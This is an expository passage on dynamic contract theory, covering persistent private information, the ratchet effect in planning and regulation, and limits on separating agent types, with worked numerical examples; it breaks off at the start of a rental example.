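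A planner without commitment can produce a similar outcome. Farhi and Werning describe a model by Sleet and Yeltekin in which the planner cares only about the people alive now and can't bind its successors. A later planner would not impose misery on its own citizens to honor an old promise. In the long run, the best arrangement such planners can sustain is the one a more patient planner would choose with full commitment.

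## Private information that persists

In the models where contracts lead to immiseration, each year's shock is independent of the last. A household that exaggerates its need this year therefore has the same prospects as one that tells the truth, and the fund's promise is worth the same to both. But incomes and abilities usually persist for years, so the two households would value the same future contract differently.

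Suppose a farmer's income is either high or low and has a 90 percent chance of staying the same from one year to the next. If the farmer reports a low income this year, the contract from next year on is worth 10 to the farmer if next year's income is high and 4 if it is low. A farmer who reported honestly has a 10 percent chance of a high income next year, so the contract is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. A farmer who hid a high income has a 90 percent chance of another one, so the contract is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.

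The fund can keep a promise of 4.6 in many ways. A contract worth 10 after a high income and 4 after a low one gives the honest farmer 4.6, and so does a contract worth 5.5 and 4.5. But the liar gets 9.4 from the first contract and only 5.4 from the second. A fund that tracked only the promise would choose whichever contract was cheaper. If it chose the first, the farmer might no longer be willing to tell the truth.

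### One promise for each type

Fernandes and Phelan (2000), in *A recursive formulation for repeated agency with history dependence*, solve this problem by adding a second number to the fund's record. Next to the promise w, the fund writes down ŵ, the utility that the contract gives a farmer who lied last year. Let v_H and v_L be what the contract is worth this year to a farmer with a high or low income who reports honestly from now on. After a report of low income, the fund must satisfy

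0.1v_H + 0.9v_L = w
0.9v_H + 0.1v_L = ŵ.

The equation for w is the promise-keeping constraint, and the equation for ŵ is the threat-keeping constraint. The fund set ŵ low enough last year to deter lying. It has to keep to that figure even though the farmer was honest, because a threat that the fund later softens would not deter lying. At the start of the contract, the farmer has made no earlier report, so the fund can choose whichever threat costs it least.

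Together, the two equations determine v_H and v_L, so the fund can record those instead. Bloedel, Krishna and Leukhina (2025) do this in *Insurance and Inequality with Persistent Private Information*, with one promise for each type the agent might have this year. The fund must also remember the last report, which it uses to work out how likely each type is and therefore what the promises will cost.

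Suppose the fund pays c to a farmer who reports a low income and promises w_H and w_L for next year. If y_L and y_H are the two incomes, a farmer whose income really is low gets

v_L = U(y_L + c) + δ(0.1w_H + 0.9w_L).

A farmer who hides a high income gets U(y_H + c) + δ(0.9w_H + 0.1w_L), and v_H must be at least this much. Subtracting v_L from both sides gives

v_H − v_L ≥ [U(y_H + c) − U(y_L + c)] + 0.8δ(w_H − w_L).

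The bracket is the benefit of having more to consume this year, which a liar would get even if shocks were independent. The last term arises because the liar has better prospects. The fund can reduce it by moving w_H and w_L closer together. But w_H − w_L is the left side of next year's constraint, so a small gap makes it harder for the fund to keep the farmer honest next year. A fund that could start afresh next year would choose a larger gap. As Phelan points out in *Recursive Optimal Mechanisms With History-Dependent, Privately-Observed Shocks*, the best contract is generally inefficient after the fact when shocks depend on history.

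The fund still has to deter only one lie at a time. A farmer's income prospects depend on this year's income and not on past reports, so terms that make honesty best for a farmer who has always reported truthfully also make it best for one who lied last year and has the same income. The procedure for finding which promises the fund can keep now works with pairs of promises instead of single numbers. In Bloedel and colleagues' model with two positively correlated incomes, the fund can keep any pair with v_H above v_L.

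Fernandes and Phelan treat hidden actions with lasting effects as the same kind of problem. In the earlier truck driver example, suppose that skipping maintenance raises the chance of a breakdown next year from 10 to 30 percent, and that the rest of the contract is worth 10 to the driver if the truck keeps running and 5 if it breaks down. The contract is then worth 9.5 to a driver who did the maintenance and 8.5 to one who skipped it. The employer has to record and deliver both figures. The figure for the negligent driver must allow for whatever that driver would do next. If the effects of maintenance last two years, the employer needs a figure for every pair of past choices, and the record grows quickly.

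### Ruling out small lies

If income can take a hundred values, the fund needs a hundred promises. Kapicka (2013), in *Efficient Allocations in Dynamic Private Information Economies with Persistent Shocks*, reduces these to a few numbers by using the first-order approach, which requires only that the agent cannot gain from a slightly false report. The fund then needs to know only how fast the contract's value changes as the agent's true type moves away from the reported one, rather than its value to every type that might have lied.

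Let θ be last year's type, θ′ this year's, and f(θ′|θ) the probability density of θ′ given θ. If the contract is worth v(θ′) to an honest agent of type θ′, the fund records the promise and its derivative:

w = ∫ v(θ′) f(θ′|θ) dθ′
Δ = ∫ v(θ′) [∂f(θ′|θ)/∂θ] dθ′.

The derivative Δ serves the same purpose as the threat-keeping constraint for a liar whose true type was very close to the report. Small lies bring no benefit if the rate at which v rises with this year's type equals the direct gain this year from having a slightly higher type, plus δ times the new Δ that the fund sets for next year.

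As with the shortcut for hidden saving, the solution needs checking afterwards, because the agent may still gain from a large lie. Kapicka gives conditions under which the approach is valid and computes an example in which workers' productivity follows a random walk.

### How long distortions last

The first-order approach gives especially clear results when the agent is risk-neutral. In the single-year job with hidden costs, the employer asked high-cost workers for too little output to reduce the information rent of low-cost workers. If costs persist, a worker with low costs this year expects low costs in later years and would earn a rent on output in those years too. The employer therefore has a reason to cut output then as well.

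Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, show that the size of these later cuts depends on the impulse response, I_t. This is the change in the cost in year t caused by a small change in the first year's cost, with all the shocks in between held fixed. Translated from their buyer and seller to the employer and worker, their result is that the employer sets output in year t so that

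value of the last unit = θ_t + I_t × F(θ₁)/f(θ₁),

where θ_t is the worker's unit cost in year t, F(θ₁) is the share of workers whose first-year cost was below this worker's, and f(θ₁) is the density at that cost. In the first year I_t is 1, and this is the single-period rule for a continuous range of costs.

Suppose costs follow an autoregressive process with coefficient 0.8, so that each year's cost is 0.8 times last year's plus an independent shock. A difference of 1 in first-year costs becomes 0.8 in the second year, 0.64 in the third and 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 in the fifth. An employer that cuts a worker's output by 2 units in the first year therefore cuts it by 0.82 units in the fifth, whatever the worker's costs were in between.

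Later shocks don't affect the size of the cut because the worker knew nothing about them when signing the contract. The employer can charge the worker in advance for the expected rent from these shocks, so the worker earns a surplus only from information held at the start. Pavan and colleagues note that carrying out a given output plan costs the employer the same as if it could observe all the later shocks. This requires the worker to be able to pay in advance or post a bond that they lose if they quit.

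If costs never change, the impulse response is always 1, and the employer repeats the single-period contract every year, which requires full commitment. If costs are independent from year to year, the impulse response is zero after the first year, and output is efficient from the second year on. Baron and Besanko worked out both extreme cases in 1984, as Battaglini and Lamba (2019) recount in *Optimal dynamic contracting*.

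The table shows the cut in output for a worker whose first-year cost is 6, when first-year costs range from 4 to 6 and one more unit is worth 16 − q to the employer.

| How costs change | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two levels, 90 percent chance of staying the same, cost high every year so far | 2 | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.25 |
| Autoregressive, coefficient 0.8 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.82 |
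| Independent each year | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two cost levels, the cut disappears for good the first time the worker's cost is low, a result Battaglini published in 2005. This is because if two workers start with different costs but have the same luck afterwards, both have low costs as soon as the one who started with a high cost does, and nothing remains of the other's initial advantage. Under the autoregressive process, the difference between their costs shrinks by a fifth each year but never disappears, so the employer keeps distorting output.

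For a general process in which next year's type depends only on this year's, the impulse response is a product with one factor for each year after the first:

I_t = Π [−∂F(θ_s|θ_{s−1})/∂θ_{s−1}] / f(θ_s|θ_{s−1}), for s = 2, …, t,

where F(θ_s|θ_{s−1}) is the probability that the type in year s is at most θ_s. Each factor measures how far a small change in one year's type shifts the next year's. A factor can exceed 1, and distortions then grow for a while before they shrink.

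Pavan and colleagues stress that the impulse response does not measure how well one type predicts another. If each year's cost is last year's plus random noise, the impulse response is 1 in every year, even when the noise is so large that the first year's cost is almost useless for predicting the fifth year's.

These patterns can reverse when the agent dislikes risk. Garrett and Pavan (2015) study a manager whose ability changes over time and is private information. Distortions shrink on average over the manager's time in the job, as in the table, if the manager's risk aversion and the persistence of ability are both small, but they grow if both are high enough.

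### When large lies pay

Economists had shown that the first-order approach works for fixed types, independent types, two-type chains and autoregressive processes. In all of these cases, the contract is monotonic, which for a worker means that having had lower costs in any year never leads to less output. Monotonicity is enough to rule out large lies as well as small ones. Battaglini and Lamba found that these cases are exceptional, because with three or more persistent types the first-order contract is usually not monotonic.

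Putting numbers into their three-type example shows the problem. A worker's unit cost is 4, 6 or 8, each equally likely in the first year. Each year after that, it stays the same with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two levels with equal probability. The job lasts three years, δ is 0.9, and one more unit is again worth 16 − q. Under the first-order approach, we consider only the worker's temptation to claim the next-higher cost.

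Take a worker who reported a cost of 6 in the first year and whose cost falls to 4 in the second. Under the first-order contract, the worker expects a surplus of 57.0 over the last two years from either telling the truth or claiming a cost of 6, but 59.5 from claiming a cost of 8.

The big lie benefits the worker because it raises third-year output. A worker who reports 6 in all three years makes 8.2 units in the third, while one who reports 6, then 8, then 6 makes the efficient 10. The employer has no reason to cut output after the report of 8, because a cost of 4 is as likely as a cost of 6 to jump to 8, so a low first-year cost no longer gives the worker any advantage. But the higher output raises the rent of a worker whose cost is 4 in the third year, and a worker whose cost is 4 now will probably still have that cost then.

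Battaglini and Lamba prove that the first-order contract fails for almost any pattern of movement between three or more types if the two sides interact often enough. It also fails when they interact only once a year, if types are persistent enough and the future matters enough. The required persistence is not extreme. In a ten-period version of the example with a discount factor of 0.9, the contract fails once the probability of keeping the same cost exceeds about 0.64.

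The first-order approach works when costs never change but fails when there is a small chance that they will. If costs are fixed, an honest worker never reports a change, so the employer can attach any terms it likes to such a report. Once a change is possible, the terms that follow it affect the employer's profit, and the first-order approach sets them in a way that gives the worker a reason to lie.

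The number of constraints soon becomes unmanageable if an employer takes every possible lie into account. Battaglini and Lamba suggest looking for the best monotonic contract, under which nobody gains by lying. It may not be the best contract overall, but the employer's loss becomes negligible as the two sides become very patient or types become very persistent. They recommend this over solving the first-order problem and checking a sample of the other constraints on a computer, since the check may miss a lie that benefits the worker.

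### Immiseration when incomes persist

Bloedel and colleagues avoid the first-order approach in their study of insurance and account for every possible understatement of income. They assume that income has a finite number of levels and can move from any level to any other with positive probability. This makes the process ergodic, so income keeps returning to every level, and this year's income is a weaker predictor of income in more distant years. Otherwise, shocks can persist in any pattern. For example, low income might often last a long time while high income quickly fades.

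The results assume that the agent is risk-averse and does not become more averse to a given gamble as consumption rises. Utility is bounded above but not below. The agent can hide income but cannot overstate it, and cannot save or borrow in secret. The results also require technical conditions, including that costs change smoothly with promises and that a best contract exists under which the fund delivers what it owes. These technical conditions are hard to verify in general, so the results are less complete than the economic assumptions alone would suggest.

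Under these conditions, the best contract always leads to immiseration, meaning that the probability that the agent's consumption and promised utility are close to their lower limits approaches 1 over time. For independent shocks or two income levels, Bloedel and colleagues prove the stronger result that both approach these limits along almost every individual path, and they expect this to hold in general.

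Their proof extends the martingale argument for independent shocks. With one promise per type, the fund has several marginal costs, and some can be negative. For instance, raising only the promise to high-income farmers can save the fund money, because it makes honesty more attractive to them. The proof therefore uses the marginal cost of raising all the promises by the same amount. In the opening example, raising 10 and 4 to 11 and 5 adds 1 to the value of the contract for both the honest farmer and the liar, so incentives don't change. This marginal cost is a martingale and converges, as with independent shocks.

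Bloedel and colleagues show that the limit is zero by looking at years that follow a report of the highest income. Nobody can overstate income, so that report must be true. The fund therefore has no threat to carry out, and its problem resembles the one with independent shocks. The marginal cost must then keep changing unless it is close to zero. Since income returns to its highest level again and again, the marginal cost can settle only at zero.

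If high incomes tend to follow high incomes, the contract also becomes increasingly sensitive to what the farmer reports. If two farmers have identical records until year T, when one has a higher income, the resulting difference in their expected lifetime utility grows without limit as T increases. At very low consumption, a small amount of money makes a large difference to utility, so the fund can provide strong incentives cheaply. It therefore gives better insurance in early years and relies on stronger incentives later, when the farmer is poor.

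Bloedel and colleagues also computed the best contract for an agent with exponential utility, two income levels and a discount factor of 0.5. They simulated 420,000 histories of 40 periods for each of four levels of persistence, with the probability of keeping the same income set at 0.5 (independent shocks), 0.65, 0.8 or 0.95. When incomes were more persistent, average consumption fell and inequality rose more slowly in the first few periods, but faster after that. The slower start was partly because a contract for someone whose income rarely changes also changes little in the early years.

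With these preferences, only the number of good and bad years matters when shocks are independent, but their order also matters when incomes are persistent. When the probability of keeping the same income was 0.8, an agent who had three bad years followed by three good ones was worse off in a new bad year than an agent who had the good years first. The first agent's utility, which is negative in this model, was about twice as far below zero.

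After several bad years in a row, the contract gives an agent who reports a low income more to consume than one who reports a high income. The fund does this to keep the values v_H and v_L close together. An agent who lied earlier is more likely than an honest one to have a high income now, so keeping v_H low makes the earlier lie less attractive.

### Permanent shocks and a corrected result

Williams (2011) reached the opposite conclusion in an influential continuous-time model of the same insurance problem. Under the contract he proposed as optimal, the agent's consumption rises without limit. In *Persistent Private Information Revisited*, Bloedel, Krishna and Strulovici (2020) found that this contract is optimal only if income shocks are permanent or the agent can secretly save and borrow.

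In the main example, the agent has exponential utility and income moves according to

dy = (μ − λy)dt + σ dZ,

where λ is the speed at which income returns to its average. If λ is zero, income follows a random walk and every shock is permanent. Williams claimed that the contract was optimal for mean-reverting incomes too, relying partly on a numerical observation.

Bloedel, Krishna and Strulovici noticed that the contract amounts to giving the agent some initial wealth and letting them save and borrow at the market interest rate. The agent saves as a precaution and eventually becomes rich, like Myerson's farmer with competing bankers. If λ is positive, the fund can do better by taxing the return on savings at a constant rate.

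The tax reduces the agent's risk by making consumption respond less to income. If the after-tax interest rate is i, an agent with these preferences consumes a fraction i/(i + λ) of each extra unit of income and saves the rest. With λ = 0.2, a tax that lowers i from 5 percent to 3 percent reduces this fraction from 0.20 to 0.13. The tax also discourages saving, which makes the agent's utility drift downwards, but some tax is always better than none if shocks fade. If shocks are permanent, λ is zero and the fraction is 1 whatever the tax, so the tax distorts saving without reducing risk.

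With permanent shocks, the fund also cannot lower a liar's utility without lowering the promise. Suppose utility is −exp(−c) and the agent hides 0.1 of income. True income stays 0.1 above reported income for as long as the agent keeps up the lie, so the agent consumes 0.1 more than the fund intends every year. This multiplies utility by exp(−0.1), or about 0.905. A promise of −10 is therefore worth −9.05 to this liar, whatever contract the fund uses to deliver it. Because the fund cannot choose the threat separately from the promise, it loses the usual reason for shifting incentives to later years.

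Williams also made an error in checking that the agent would tell the truth. His analysis did not allow an agent who had misreported to correct the report later, so it ruled out temporary lies. Bloedel, Krishna and Strulovici show that the contract still induces honesty, because it gives the agent the consumption the agent would choose by saving and borrowing independently. They also show that the results hold in discrete time, whereas Williams had attributed part of the difference from earlier work to his use of continuous time.

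The best contract with a constant savings tax leads to ruin if income returns to its average quickly and to ever-rising consumption if it returns slowly. When shocks fade, a more complicated contract does better under some technical conditions. The immiseration theorem of Bloedel, Krishna and Leukhina suggests that this better contract would lead to ruin however quickly or slowly income returns to its average. But their theorem covers only a finite number of income levels, while income in Williams's model varies continuously and has no upper or lower limit. Nobody has worked out the fully optimal contract for his model with mean-reverting income.

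## Why good performance is hidden: target revision and two-period models

The contracts for persistent private information depend on a principal that keeps to terms it set before it learned anything about the agent. Soviet planners made no such commitment, and based each factory's output plan partly on what the factory had produced before. The director's pay depended on meeting the plan. Harrison (2010) reports in *Forging Success* that a director whose monthly output was 1 percent short of the plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary. A factory that far exceeded this year's plan could expect a higher one next year, which it might miss, so a cautious director produced just enough to meet the current plan.

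Piece-rate workers face the same problem. Suppose a worker earns a dollar a piece, makes 100 pieces a day, and then finds a way to make 130. If the employer responds by cutting the rate to 77 cents, the worker produces 30 percent more for about the same daily pay. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock so that they would not look too productive.

Economists have disagreed about whether Soviet planners raised targets in response to good results. David Granick argued in 1980 that the statistics showed they did not. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* defends the usual view that they did, partly by reinterpreting Granick's Soviet sources. It also uses East German data showing that planners adjusted targets after the fact, partly in response to performance.

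### A target that follows output

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, studied an enterprise whose future targets depend on its current performance through a fixed rule. In a simple version, a manager earns a bonus of b for each unit of output above the target and loses b for each unit below it. The planner then moves the target by a fraction λ of the difference:

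next target = current target + λ(output − current target).

One more unit of output this year earns the manager b at once. It also raises next year's target by λ, which costs the manager λb. If output then returns to its old level, the target gradually comes back down. It is still λ(1 − λ) higher the year after next, λ(1 − λ)² higher the year after that, and so on. At an interest rate of r, the present value of all these losses is

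λb/(1 + r) + λ(1 − λ)b/(1 + r)² + … = bλ/(r + λ),

which leaves the manager with an effective bonus of

b − bλ/(r + λ) = b × r/(r + λ).

If the interest rate is 10 percent and the target rises by 30 percent of any overshoot, the effective bonus is a quarter of the nominal one. An extra unit that earns the manager 100 this year costs 30 next year, 21 the year after, 14.7 the year after that, and so on. Without discounting, these losses would add up to exactly 100, so the manager gains only because they come later. A more patient manager therefore has less reason to work, whereas patience reduced the loss from hidden effort when the principal could be trusted.

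The planner can slow the revisions. Lowering λ from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the effective bonus to half the nominal one. The planner can also keep λ at 0.3 and quadruple the bonus, which restores the original incentive. Both remedies work because the planner fixes the rule in advance, so the manager knows how each unit of output will affect later targets.

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, note that Holmstrom, who also assumed a fixed rule, found that revising targets is generally better than never changing them. But they doubt that real planners bind themselves or their successors to such a rule. Planners learn about a factory from sources other than its output, and a binding rule would have to specify in advance how they will use all this information.

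### A planner free to choose next year's terms

Freixas and colleagues therefore study a planner that sees the first year's output and then sets the second-year terms it likes best. A firm's productivity is either high or low and stays the same for both years. The firm knows its productivity, but the planner knows only the probabilities. Each year the planner offers a fixed payment plus a bonus for each unit of output, and the firm chooses how much to produce. The planner wants to leave the firm with little surplus, because raising a dollar in taxes costs society more than a dollar.

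A planner that knew the firm's productivity would set the bonus at s, the social value of a unit of output divided by the cost of raising a dollar, and choose a fixed payment that left the firm no surplus. If the planner does not know the productivity, the fixed payment has to be high enough for an unproductive firm to accept the contract, so a productive firm keeps some surplus, called an information rent. This rent increases with the bonus, so in a one-year contract the planner sets the bonus below s.

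How far the planner sets the bonus below s depends on its beliefs about the firm. If it is sure that the firm is unproductive, it sees no rent to save by lowering the bonus, so it sets the bonus at s. A productive firm therefore earns the most when the planner mistakes it for an unproductive one.

An unproductive firm expects no surplus in the second year whatever the planner believes, so in the first year it produces the amount that suits it best. A productive firm can also produce the amount that suits it best, but this reveals its productivity and it loses its second-year surplus. Or it can produce as little as an unproductive firm and give up bonuses it could easily have earned in the first year. Productive firms conceal their productivity when the first-year bonus is low, because they give up little by doing so, and reveal it when the bonus is high enough.

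In between, a productive firm hides its productivity only some of the time. If it always did, the planner would learn nothing from low output and would set the second-year bonus too low to make hiding worthwhile. If it never did, the planner would conclude from low output that the firm was unproductive, and would set a bonus high enough to make hiding worthwhile. The firm therefore randomizes, with probabilities that leave the planner just uncertain enough to set a bonus at which hiding and revealing are equally good for the firm.

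Suppose that producing y units costs the firm y²/(2θ), where θ is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose each dollar of public money costs society $1.25. In a single year, the best bonus is 0.94s. If a second year follows, every productive firm hides its productivity at any first-year bonus up to 1.26s, and all productive firms reveal it only if the bonus is at least 1.34s. The planner does best with a first-year bonus of about 1.28s, at which a productive firm reveals its productivity with a probability of about 0.6.

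The planner pays more per extra unit than it would if it knew the firm's productivity, because a high bonus makes it costly for the firm to hide that productivity. Freixas and colleagues prove that the first-year bonus is never lower than the bonus that would be best in a single year, provided that a higher bonus makes hiding more costly. The two can be equal if the future matters little, because productive firms then reveal themselves anyway.

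Separating the types is harder when they are similar. If the productive firm in the example were only 10 percent more productive than the other, the planner would need a bonus of more than 3s to make it reveal its type every time. Knowing the type would also be worth very little, so the planner would let the two pool.

The planner can also set first-year terms that an unproductive firm cannot accept. A productive firm can then hide its productivity only by producing nothing, which is less tempting than cutting output slightly. Freixas and colleagues find that this policy can be best even when a planner facing only one year would want both types to operate.

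In the 1970s, the Soviet Union introduced a scheme that let managers choose their own targets within limits and encouraged them to reveal what their factories could do. Suppose a factory earns 6 for each unit in its target, gains 4 for each unit above it and loses 8 for each unit below it. A manager who expects to produce 100 units earns 600 by announcing 100, but only 580 by announcing 90 or 110. In a single year the manager should be honest, but a manager who expects the planner to use this year's figures against the factory next year may still hold back. Freixas and colleagues conclude that the ratchet effect arises under this scheme as well.

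### Taking the money and running

A linear bonus pays both types at the same rate. If the principal can offer a menu instead, it can try to compensate an efficient agent directly for the rent the agent will lose by being honest. This compensation creates a temptation that inefficient agents would not face in a single period.

Suppose an employer values q units of output at 5q − q²/2. A worker's unit cost is either 1 or 2 and is the same in both years. The worker also gives up 1 a year in earnings elsewhere. An employer that knew the worker's costs would buy 4 units from a low-cost worker for 5, or 3 units from a high-cost worker for 7. Either payment would leave the worker no surplus.

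Now suppose the employer doesn't know the costs, can offer only one-year contracts, and wants the two types to choose these efficient outputs in the first year. The offer meant for high-cost workers is 7 for 3 units. A low-cost worker who takes it earns a surplus of 3. The employer then believes that the worker has high costs and makes the same offer next year, which gives the worker another 3. With δ = 0.9, the two surpluses are worth 5.7 today. A low-cost worker who reveals the truth will earn no surplus next year, so the employer must pay all of the 5.7 up front, which brings the offer for 4 units to 10.7.

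But then high-cost workers also want the offer of 8 for 4 units. A high-cost worker who accepts it gives up 1 in outside earnings and still comes out 1.7 ahead. The employer then believes this worker has low costs and offers only 5 for 4 units the next year. The worker turns the offer down and takes the outside job. Economists call this strategy "take the money and run". It would not work if the employer could commit to a two-year contract and pay the rent year by year, because the worker would have to stay to collect it.

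To see what separation requires in general, let t_L and t_H be the first-year payments for outputs q_L and q_H, meant for low-cost and high-cost workers. A low-cost worker reveals the truth only if

t_L − q_L − 1 ≥ t_H − q_H − 1 + 3δ.

A high-cost worker refuses to take the money and run only if

t_H − 2q_H − 1 ≥ t_L − 2q_L − 1.

If we add the two constraints, the payments cancel and leave

q_L − q_H ≥ 3δ.

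This condition must hold whatever the payments are. With δ = 0.9, the outputs must differ by at least 2.7, although the efficient outputs differ by only 1. If the two types are equally likely, the most profitable way to separate them while employing both is to offer a choice between a payment of 9.7 for 4.35 units and a payment of 4.3 for 1.65 units. The low-cost worker then produces too much, since the last unit costs 1 and is worth only 0.65. The high-cost worker produces little more than half the efficient amount.

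The employer could instead offer everyone 7 for 3 units in the first year, learn nothing, and use the best single-year menu in the second. The table compares both approaches to full commitment, under which the employer uses the single-year menu twice.

| Arrangement | Expected profit, year 1 | Expected profit, year 2 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 4.00 | 4.00 | 7.60 |
| Short-term contracts, separation in year 1 | 2.59 | 5.25 | 7.31 |
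| Short-term contracts, one offer in year 1 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 7.10 |

Separation is expensive for the employer in the first period, but it is worthwhile here because the types are very different and the second period counts for less than the first. If the second period instead stands for a longer future and δ is 1.5, the employer earns 9.5 from the single offer and at most about 9.1 from separation, even if it turns away high-cost workers in the first period.

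Laffont and Tirole (1987), in *Comparative Statics of the Optimal Dynamic Incentive Contract*, solved a two-type model of this kind for a regulated firm. They found that the constraints on both types can bind at once, whereas in a single period only the efficient type is tempted to lie. This allows several kinds of equilibrium, including one in which both types randomize between the same two cost levels. They had to find the optimal scheme numerically.

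The required gap in the example is 3δ because the employer buys 3 units in the second year from a worker it believes to have high costs. If it could stick to the 2 units in the single-year menu, a low-cost worker would gain only 2 from hiding its costs, and the required gap would fall from 2.7 to 1.8. *Consumer Standards as a Strategic Device to Mitigate Ratchet Effects* (Fiocco and Strausz, 2012) emphasizes a regulator's similar temptation to raise output after learning that a firm is inefficient. An efficient firm has more reason to exaggerate its costs if it expects the regulator to do this.

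A long-term contract doesn't always remove the temptation to take early gains and then leave. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015), in *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement*, study a buyer and a seller who face only limited penalties for breaking their contract. A high-cost seller may then want to sell large amounts at high prices early on and break the contract later.

### Why no scheme separates a continuum of types

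Separation does not get easier as the two types become more alike. Suppose the unit costs in the example are 1.9 and 2, so the efficient outputs are 3.1 and 3. A low-cost worker who hides this year gains only 0.3 next year instead of 3. But each extra unit in the low-cost contract also costs a high-cost worker only 0.1 more than it costs a low-cost worker, so the employer needs a large difference in output to deter the high-cost worker from taking that contract. The two effects cancel, and the outputs must still differ by 2.7.

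The gaps add up when there are more types. If there are eleven possible costs, from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.1, the employer needs a gap between each type and the next, so the outputs of the most and least efficient workers must differ by at least 31 units. But the employer has no use for more than 5 units from any worker.

Laffont and Tirole (1988) prove that full separation is impossible when there is a continuum of types. A regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two years. The project costs β − e, where β measures the firm's inefficiency and e is its effort to cut costs. The regulator observes the cost, reimburses it and adds a payment, but sees neither β nor e. Effort gives the firm's manager a disutility ψ(e), measured in dollars, and is efficient when saving another dollar adds a dollar of disutility.

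Suppose a first-year scheme led every type to choose a different cost. The regulator would then know β in the second year and leave the firm no surplus. We can compare what a firm would lose and gain by imitating a slightly less efficient one.

For example, let ψ(e) = e²/2 and suppose the firm keeps every dollar it saves in the first year, so its best effort is 1. If it imitates a firm whose β is 0.1 higher, it lowers its effort to 0.9 and loses only 0.005. In the second year, the regulator sets a cost that the less efficient firm could reach with an effort of 1. The real firm reaches it with 0.9 and gains 0.095, which is worth about 0.086 today. If the firm exaggerates its β by only 0.01, the discounted gain falls to about 0.009, but the loss falls a hundredfold, to 0.00005. Because the loss is second-order in the size of the lie and the gain is first-order, a small enough lie always leaves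 the firm better off.

The regulator could try to stop this by paying more for low costs in the first year, so that even a small lie costs the firm a first-order amount. But then a firm would gain by imitating a slightly more efficient one. It would work a little harder in the first year, collect the higher payment and quit before the second.

To put the two temptations together, let G(β̂) be the first-year payoff to a firm of type β when it chooses the cost meant for type β̂. A firm that imitates a more efficient type gets nothing in the second year, the same as if it had been honest. To deter this, the payoff must not rise as β̂ falls below β. A firm that imitates a type dβ less efficient gains δdβ in the second year, so its first-year payoff must fall by at least that much. At β̂ = β, the slope of G must therefore satisfy both

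G′ ≥ 0 and G′ ≤ −δ,

which is impossible. Before taking this step, Laffont and Tirole show that less efficient types must have higher costs in any separating scheme, which ensures that the slope exists for almost every type.

The proof depends on the firm's freedom to quit. In models where people signal their ability, for instance by getting an education, someone gains about as much from looking slightly better as they would lose from looking slightly worse, so the same incentive can deter lies in both directions. Here, the firm loses nothing by looking more efficient than it is, because it can refuse the demanding terms that follow. Laffont and Tirole note that Baron and Besanko found that separation is possible when the firm has committed to stay and the regulator has promised to treat it fairly.

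### How much the regulator can learn

The regulator can still divide firms into groups and set one cost target for each, but the targets can't be close together. If ψ(e) = αe²/2, any two targets that firms choose in such an arrangement must be at least δ/α apart.

To see why, suppose a firm is indifferent between two neighboring targets. The easier target saves a slightly less efficient firm more effort than it saves the first firm. As β rises, this advantage grows at a rate of α times the distance between the targets, but the second-year rent from choosing the easier target falls at a rate of δ. If the distance is less than δ/α, the second effect is stronger, and the less efficient firm chooses the harder target.

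Since the efficient effort is 1/α, the minimum distance between targets is δ times the cost reduction an efficient regulator would ask for. Suppose α is 1, δ is 0.9, and β is uniformly distributed between 10 and 10.5. The efficient costs then run from 9 to 9.5, but any two targets must be at least 0.9 apart, so one of them has to be far from efficient for everyone who chooses it.

A single target does much less damage. If public money again costs society $1.25 per dollar, the best single target is a cost of 9.3. The most efficient firm meets it with an effort of 0.7 and the least efficient with 1.2, which is above the efficient level of 1. If the relationship lasted only one year, the regulator would ask the most efficient firm for an effort of 1 and the least efficient for 0.9. Average effort is 0.95 in both cases. Laffont and Tirole find that, with quadratic disutility and uniformly distributed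 types, the ratchet effect under the best single target shifts first-year effort from the most efficient firms to the least efficient without reducing the average.

In the second year, the regulator knows no more than at the start and offers the best single-year scheme. The most efficient firms then work harder than they did in the first year, and the least efficient firms work less hard. Payments now differ between firms, whereas in the first year they were the same for every firm.

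Laffont and Tirole prove that heavy pooling is unavoidable when the regulator has little uncertainty about β. As the range of types shrinks, the loss from a single target tends to zero, but the loss from targets that stay far apart does not. A scheme can therefore beat the best single target only if almost all types choose the same cost, or if the pattern of choices is extremely complicated. In the second case, firms with very different efficiency still choose the same cost, and as efficiency rises, the preferred choice can switch between two costs infinitely often.

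They constructed an example of a complicated scheme, in which the most efficient firms choose the lower of two costs and all the others randomize between them. Because such schemes exist, they could not prove that a single target is always best when uncertainty is small. But a regulator that limits itself to simple groupings will choose a single target in that case. Under the same conditions but with only one year, the best scheme would separate every type, however small the uncertainty.

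These results do not depend on having a continuum of types. With a finite number of types, the regulator may be able to separate them, but the costs it would have to ask for move outside any fixed range as the types get closer together. Even if β can change from year to year, any scheme that fully separates the types does worse than the best single target when next year's β is very likely to be close to this year's.

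Laffont and Tirole assume that the regulator and the firm have the same discount factor. They note that a regulator that expects to be replaced may care less about the second year than the firm does, and would then find separation even less attractive. The firm still demands full compensation for its future rent, while most of the benefit of knowing its type goes to the regulator's successor. Random variation in costs, which their model leaves out, would make one year's result a less reliable sign of the firm's efficiency. The model also ends after two years, whereas a firm that expects a longer relationship has more future rent to lose by revealing its type.

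## Short-term contracts over a long horizon

A longer relationship gives an efficient agent more to lose by revealing its type, but it also gives the principal more time to learn that type and use the knowledge. Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, worked out which effect is stronger when a seller deals repeatedly with the same buyer.

### Renting to a buyer with a hidden valuation

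Suppose a buyer values a year's use of a machine at either 10 or 6. The value never changes, and only the buyer knows it. Each year the seller, who has no costs, names a rent that the buyer accepts or refuses. The probability that the value is 10 is 80 percent, and both sides have a discount factor of δ = 0.9. A seller with full commitment would charge 10 every year and earn 8 a year on average. If the probability of the high value were below 60 percent, the seller would prefer to charge 6, which the buyer would accept at either value, and would lose nothing by being unable to commit.

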